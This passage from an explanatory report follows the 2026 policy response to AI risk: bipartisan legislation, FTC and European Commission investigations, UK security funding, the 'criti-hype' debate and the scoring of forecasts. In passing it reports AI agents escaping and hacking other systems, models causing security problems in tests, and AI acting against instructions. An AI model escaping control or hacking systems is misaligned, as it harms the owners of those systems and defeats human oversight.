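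Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties cooperate more easily when legislators present AI as creating a new problem, such as an unreadable program, than when they present it as making an old and divisive one worse. Novelty helps because neither party has taken a side yet, which has little to do with excitement or fear. A bill against racial discrimination brings decades of conflict with it, even if the software is new.

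The evidence is suggestive at best. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted answered the survey, all four laws studied had passed, and all of the evidence predates ChatGPT. In Idaho, the appeal to novelty also served a long-standing interest of bail insurers, whose trade group helped write the bill. They lose business when courts release defendants without bail, which the programs might encourage.

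Events in 2026 only partly fit the argument. Lieu and Moran's "kill switch" bill was bipartisan, and extinction by AI is a very unfamiliar problem for legislatures. But most of the members who demanded action after Coxon's resignation were Democrats, and Trump resisted new oversight. As the minority party, Democrats had an obvious reason to criticize the majority for inaction. How they act once they control Congress in January 2027 will be a better test.

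### Regulators and the incidents

While Congress debated, agencies used existing powers to act on the escapes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). The investigation had begun in the summer, so Coxon's resignation cannot have caused it. The FTC used its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it has had since 1938.

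The legacy of 2023 mattered more in Europe. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. The reason is again that agents escaped and hacked other systems. Since August 2026 the AI Act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

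These powers come from the rules on general-purpose models, which became a central part of the Act only after ChatGPT appeared. They are the best evidence from this period that a burst of attention can leave something useful behind, because they were in force when a relevant incident happened. They may still fail their first test, because some lawyers think an exemption for research covers models that companies are still testing (The Next Web, October 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*).

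Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects Britain's new funding with pressure on governments after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models caused security problems in tests. Besides the £120 million for the institute, HM Treasury announced £165 million for protection against biological threats, £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses in computer systems and £60 million for cyber defences. Research on how AI will change jobs gets £10 million a year.

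The categories of dramatic and ordinary danger overlap in this package, though it could look like another case of dramatic dangers taking priority over an ordinary one. Cyberattacks already happen every day, while much of the feared job loss is still a forecast. The biological money includes £65 million for tracking dangerous germs and developing treatments, so alarm about AI also brought money for fighting infectious disease, a much older hazard.

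These responses, which brought money or legal force, addressed things that had already happened. The claim that AI may soon kill everyone had so far led to speeches, a proposed committee and a bill that was unlikely to pass. The effects of the two are hard to separate completely, because officials who read about the escapes in September also read about extinction in the same newspapers.

### Whether alarm serves the companies

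Lee Vinsel's complaint about "criti-hype" came back in September 2026. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) argue that Coxon had set off a "mass panic" that was bad for policy. They suggest that AI companies may have wanted to slow down to save money rather than for safety, since Anthropic and OpenAI were spending heavily and a slower race would cost them less. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had published an essay asking the industry to slow down and suggesting that the largest companies be allowed to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen see this as the beginning of a cartel and want the government to use the laws it already has.

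Phillips replied in *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine. He accepts that technology companies have exaggerated before and that earlier alarms, including the one about grey goo, came to nothing. But he writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf is that "wolves are real" and that false alarms make people slower to respond to them. He points out that many of the people giving warnings, such as independent academics and the governor of the Bank of England, have no stake in an AI company. A warning may also be true even if it helps a company.

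Phillips is right that motive and truth are separate questions. Wimbish and Dayen's remedy doesn't depend on motive either, because the FTC could investigate a hacking incident whether or not executives were sincere. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, notes that Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, agreed that September that existing law could handle much of AI regulation. Khan wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books", though she also supported new efforts alongside them. Lind wants regulators to judge AI by its use in each sector, much as American agencies judged genetically modified crops as products, regardless of how scientists had made them.

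Most existing law works after damage has occurred, which is the weakness of relying on it. Huber's distinction between setting standards and screening applies here. Sanders and Casar would screen advanced systems before release, which makes sense if the first serious accident could be too severe to recover from, but is needlessly burdensome if accidents will be small enough to learn from.

If the companies had expected alarm to help them, the results by December were disappointing:

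- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company would not sell shares to the public in 2026, given what was happening with safety.
- OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a model that had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend, as Reuters (September 2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.
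- Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press (September 2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.
- The FTC was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and the European Commission was preparing to do so.

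These costs count against the idea that alarm is simply good marketing. They are weaker evidence of what executives intended, because people can misjudge the effect of their own publicity. Some are also consistent with both sincere alarm and marketing. A company with poor finances might welcome a respectable reason to delay a share sale. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, which commits them to less than a national law would.

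The argument from corporate interest is least convincing when applied to employees. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, which could dissolve their employers and send colleagues to prison. The argument is stronger when applied to the proposal that rivals should coordinate. An agreement to slow down could both reduce a real danger and protect the profits of the companies that sign it, and a competition authority would need to examine its terms to judge how much it did of each.

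### Which earlier claims were hype

A prediction that came true may still have been hype if the evidence at the time did not support it. But scoring old forecasts is a useful check, because it shows in which direction people tended to be wrong.

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts about AI. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd estimates that the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted that the best model would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics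 problems, by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on the risks of AI, and he chose which forecasts to score. But revenue and test scores are hard to distort, and his own forecast was among the failures. The forecasts also cover only one period of unusually fast progress and probably share the same mistakes, so they do not show that people will keep underestimating AI.

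Claims that models would improve quickly were therefore mostly not exaggerated, but some dismissals of AI were. According to Phillips, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's 2025 book *The AI Con* treats AI as little more than elaborate autocomplete. That view was already a doubtful guide to what models could do, and it is less useful now that they solve nearly all the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark.

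The warning that AI systems might act against instructions, which critics in 2023 could still call science fiction, has come true in a small way. AI has not produced the cure for cancer that Senator Blumenthal listed among its uses. Company leaders' slight over-optimism matters more than its size suggests, because they testify to Congress far more often than superforecasters do.

Todd's results are much weaker evidence about extinction. A model can improve faster than expected without becoming more likely to kill anyone, and being right about revenue does not show that a forecaster can predict catastrophes. Coxon's warning covers the years to 2030. Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036, and human survival until then would not refute a 10% chance.
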